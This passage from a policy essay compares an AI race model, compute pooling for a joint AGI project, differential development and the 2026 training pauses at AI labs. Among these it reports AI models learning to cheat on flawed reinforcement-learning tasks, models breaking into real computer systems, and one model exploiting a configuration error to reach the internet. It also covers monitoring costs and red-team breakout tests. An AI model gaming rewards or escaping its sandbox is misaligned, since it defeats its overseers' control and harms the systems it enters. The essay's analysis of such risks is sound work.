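| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 6, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

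In a 2013 model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues, disaster is least likely when no team knows who is ahead. If every team knows, the leader sets its level of safety at its lead divided by its enmity toward the other teams, so it takes more risks when a rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were nearly ignorant even of their own position, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now compare scores on public tests, and their leads are short, so the more dangerous case, where every team knows who is ahead, probably fits better.

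The harmful information in this model is about who is ahead. Rivals could still benefit from exchanging information about their precautions, but the model doesn't include any way to check them. If teams could check, they could agree to take more precautions together. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams, and they note that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

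The percentages depend heavily on *µ*, so they are not forecasts. If *µ* were 2 instead of 1, two teams that knew nothing about anyone's skill would take full precautions even at an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough, so a single team with no rivals would have no reason to take risks. If nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, a monopoly would still be dangerous, though it would have more time to learn how.

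Two other assumptions may make racing look worse than it is. One is that the winner takes everything, which is realistic only if a small lead becomes decisive. The other is that precautions always slow a developer down. Skipping them can also cause delays, since a developer whose AI breaks into another company's computers may have to stop work and repair its own security.

### Pooling chips could bring AGI sooner

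Coordination could slow AI development, but a joint project could also speed it up. Governments could order chips years ahead, commission power plants and waive planning rules to enable the three- to tenfold larger training runs in Forethought's Intelsat for AGI plan. MacAskill accepts that this would speed up AI, but would "gladly trade earlier-AGI" for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start.

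According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A run *k* times larger than normal therefore brings training compute forward by

*log(k) ÷ log(5)* years.

That is about 0.7 years for a threefold increase and 1.4 years for a tenfold one. If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, the same increases would equal 1.2 and 2.5 years of growth.

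*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) makes a similar estimate for a project run by the US government. Pooling computing power in one organisation would give it four to five times as much as the largest existing project and put it about a year ahead of the trend. If the government also spent the same share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak, about $244 billion a year, the project could be two years ahead by the end of 2027.

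The money needed for a joint AI project now looks less exceptional. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A joint project would differ from the present industry mainly by putting more of the chips under one organisation.

How much computing power a joint project would gain depends on whose chips it could use. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together used less than half. Merging all five would therefore have given the project at most about three to five times OpenAI's computing power. To reach ten times, it would have needed most or all of the world's supply. The project could still have done a much larger training run by moving chips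 away from customers and experiments, leaving less computing power for both.

These figures measure how far ahead the computing would be, not how much sooner AGI would arrive. Larger runs need time for preparatory experiments, and Berg and Ho mention that GPT-4.5 took longer and more work than expected. Building also takes longer at larger scales. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes an extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase in a developer's stock of chips. If a project had to build its whole tenfold increase from scratch, that delay could use up most of the 1.4 years.

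MacAskill's trade makes sense if time close to AGI is worth more than time now. Researchers could use a pause to study the systems that worry them instead of guessing what those systems will be like. But larger runs would immediately shorten the time available for alignment research and new laws, while the pauses would depend on later decisions by the project's members. If a rival stole the model, the project could also lose its lead before using it to pause.

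### Choosing which abilities come first

Developers could also try to build the safer kinds of AI first. This would be an example of differential technological development, an idea Bostrom set out in his book *Superintelligence*. It means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it, as Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues explain in *Differential technology development*.

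MacAskill of Forethought thinks the most worrying AI ability is doing AI research, because an intelligence explosion depends on it. He would give a joint AI project a monopoly only on very large training runs aimed at AI that could automate machine-learning research or chip design, or help make catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

Governments would meanwhile use grants, prizes and advance orders to encourage AI that helps people cope with rapid change. His examples are forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning, education and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Some of these abilities would benefit a country even if its rival had them. For example, an AI that could find workable treaties would help the United States more if China had one too.

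MacAskill expects enforcement to be manageable because few companies can afford such large training runs. Inspectors could test models at intervals during training or work inside the companies. One reader replied that it would be hard to define precisely which AI can do AI research. MacAskill compares the rule to the law on financial fraud, which works without a precise list of every offence. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because courts usually deal with fraud after it has happened, and someone might copy a forbidden model before a court could act. MacAskill also recognises that outsiders might retrain a permitted model until it gained the forbidden abilities.

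Useful and dangerous AI abilities can be closely connected. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reported large advances in both coding and cybersecurity in one model, Astra. A model that can find flaws in a program can help someone repair them or break in. Coding is also a large part of AI research, so a rule against AI that automates this research might have to restrict coding, one of the most useful things AI does.

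OpenAI separated Astra's legitimate uses from its forbidden ones at release rather than during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that only selected testers would at first get the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would catch some of the rest, but would also interrupt some legitimate work. None of these measures removes the model's cybersecurity abilities, so anyone who stole an unprotected copy could use them.

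The restriction would also be expensive. Epoch AI found that demand for frontier models in 2026 grew especially fast for coding and for agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, though MacAskill thinks companies could still make large profits from AI that cannot do AI research. Safety work would suffer too, since OpenAI expects AI to do most of its security work soon.

Helpful abilities are easier to separate from dangerous ones in narrow systems. A program that plays chess better than any human cannot design a chip. Forecasting and policy advice require a much broader understanding of the world, so a model that excelled at them might be quite good at AI research too. A joint project could favour helpful uses and delay the most dangerous training, but it probably could not get all the helpful abilities without some of the dangerous ones.

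### The pauses of 2026

Companies slowed some of their own work in 2026 without any agreement. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. A model can learn to cheat if the tasks are badly designed.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks | About a month |
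| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

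The summer pauses followed incidents in which the companies' models had broken into real computer systems. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. In September another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of its systems and it had repaired the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

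Anthropic's April freeze came before the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use.

Anthropic's November delay was more unusual. Amodei wrote in an essay that no incident had caused it and that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment before training its next generation of models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

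These decisions show that companies in a close race will sometimes give up speed for safety. Precautions can also save time, since OpenAI lost weeks of training because of weak security. Customers and staff may also reward caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to fall so far behind that customers left.

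But the pauses were short. At Epoch AI's growth rate, training compute rises by about 20% in six weeks, and a tenfold increase takes about twelve times as long as Anthropic's delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a brief delay puts a company acting alone at a disadvantage.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a stronger commitment, its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its stated reason concerned what would happen if one developer paused to add safety measures. The later pauses show that Anthropic was still willing to slow down, but without the promise it could decide each time whether the drawbacks were acceptable.

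Competition also seems to have limited a newer rule. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to rivals and to investors who want new models quickly. The rule delays each generation by at most two weeks, and probably less, because Anthropic can keep using its older models in the meantime.

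Outsiders also could do little to confirm what the companies had done. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. Anthropic similarly distinguishes a company that puts safety before its own speed from an arrangement that stops companies from undercutting one another.

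Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) concluded in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that governance below the level of the state reduces some risks but is not always sufficient. The pauses fit that conclusion. A company can repair its training systems alone, but it cannot give itself a year to solve alignment if its competitors keep developing AI.

### A joint project, a treaty and loose agreements compared

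| | Corner-cutting | Speed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project | Less among members; perhaps more between the project and outsiders | Faster at first, with more room to pause later | Members choose what to build first |
| Treaty to halt | Much less, if states keep it | Much slower, for as long as the limits work | Specialised AI continues; more capable general AI waits |
| Loose agreements | Slightly less, if they build trust | Little change | Limits on particular uses |

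A joint project would reduce the number of racing teams, but leaving China out could increase enmity. In the race model, if everyone knows everyone's skill, going from five teams with an enmity of 0.5 to two with an enmity of 1 leaves the chance of disaster at 67%. The project would be safer if pooling chips gave it a long lead, because a leader far enough ahead can take full precautions and still win. Its safety would therefore depend on the same extra computing power that brought AGI closer, and on members agreeing to slow down once they were ahead.

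A treaty would slow AI the most, though perhaps only for a few years if its restrictions on research failed. States that kept the treaty would have little reason to cut corners, since nobody could legally win the race. A government that broke it might be especially careless, because it would want to finish before inspectors found its project. The treaty would hold back helpful general systems along with dangerous ones, though its technical body could approve exceptions.

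Loose agreements would not end the race to develop AI. They could reduce hostility a little, and rules such as keeping humans involved in military decisions would affect how armies use AI, but not which abilities developers create. They might affect the pace most through shared tests and outside evaluators, who could confirm that a company had stopped a training run when it said it had. Each company could then pause with less risk of being deceived by the others, which could make pauses of a few weeks last longer, at least among American companies.
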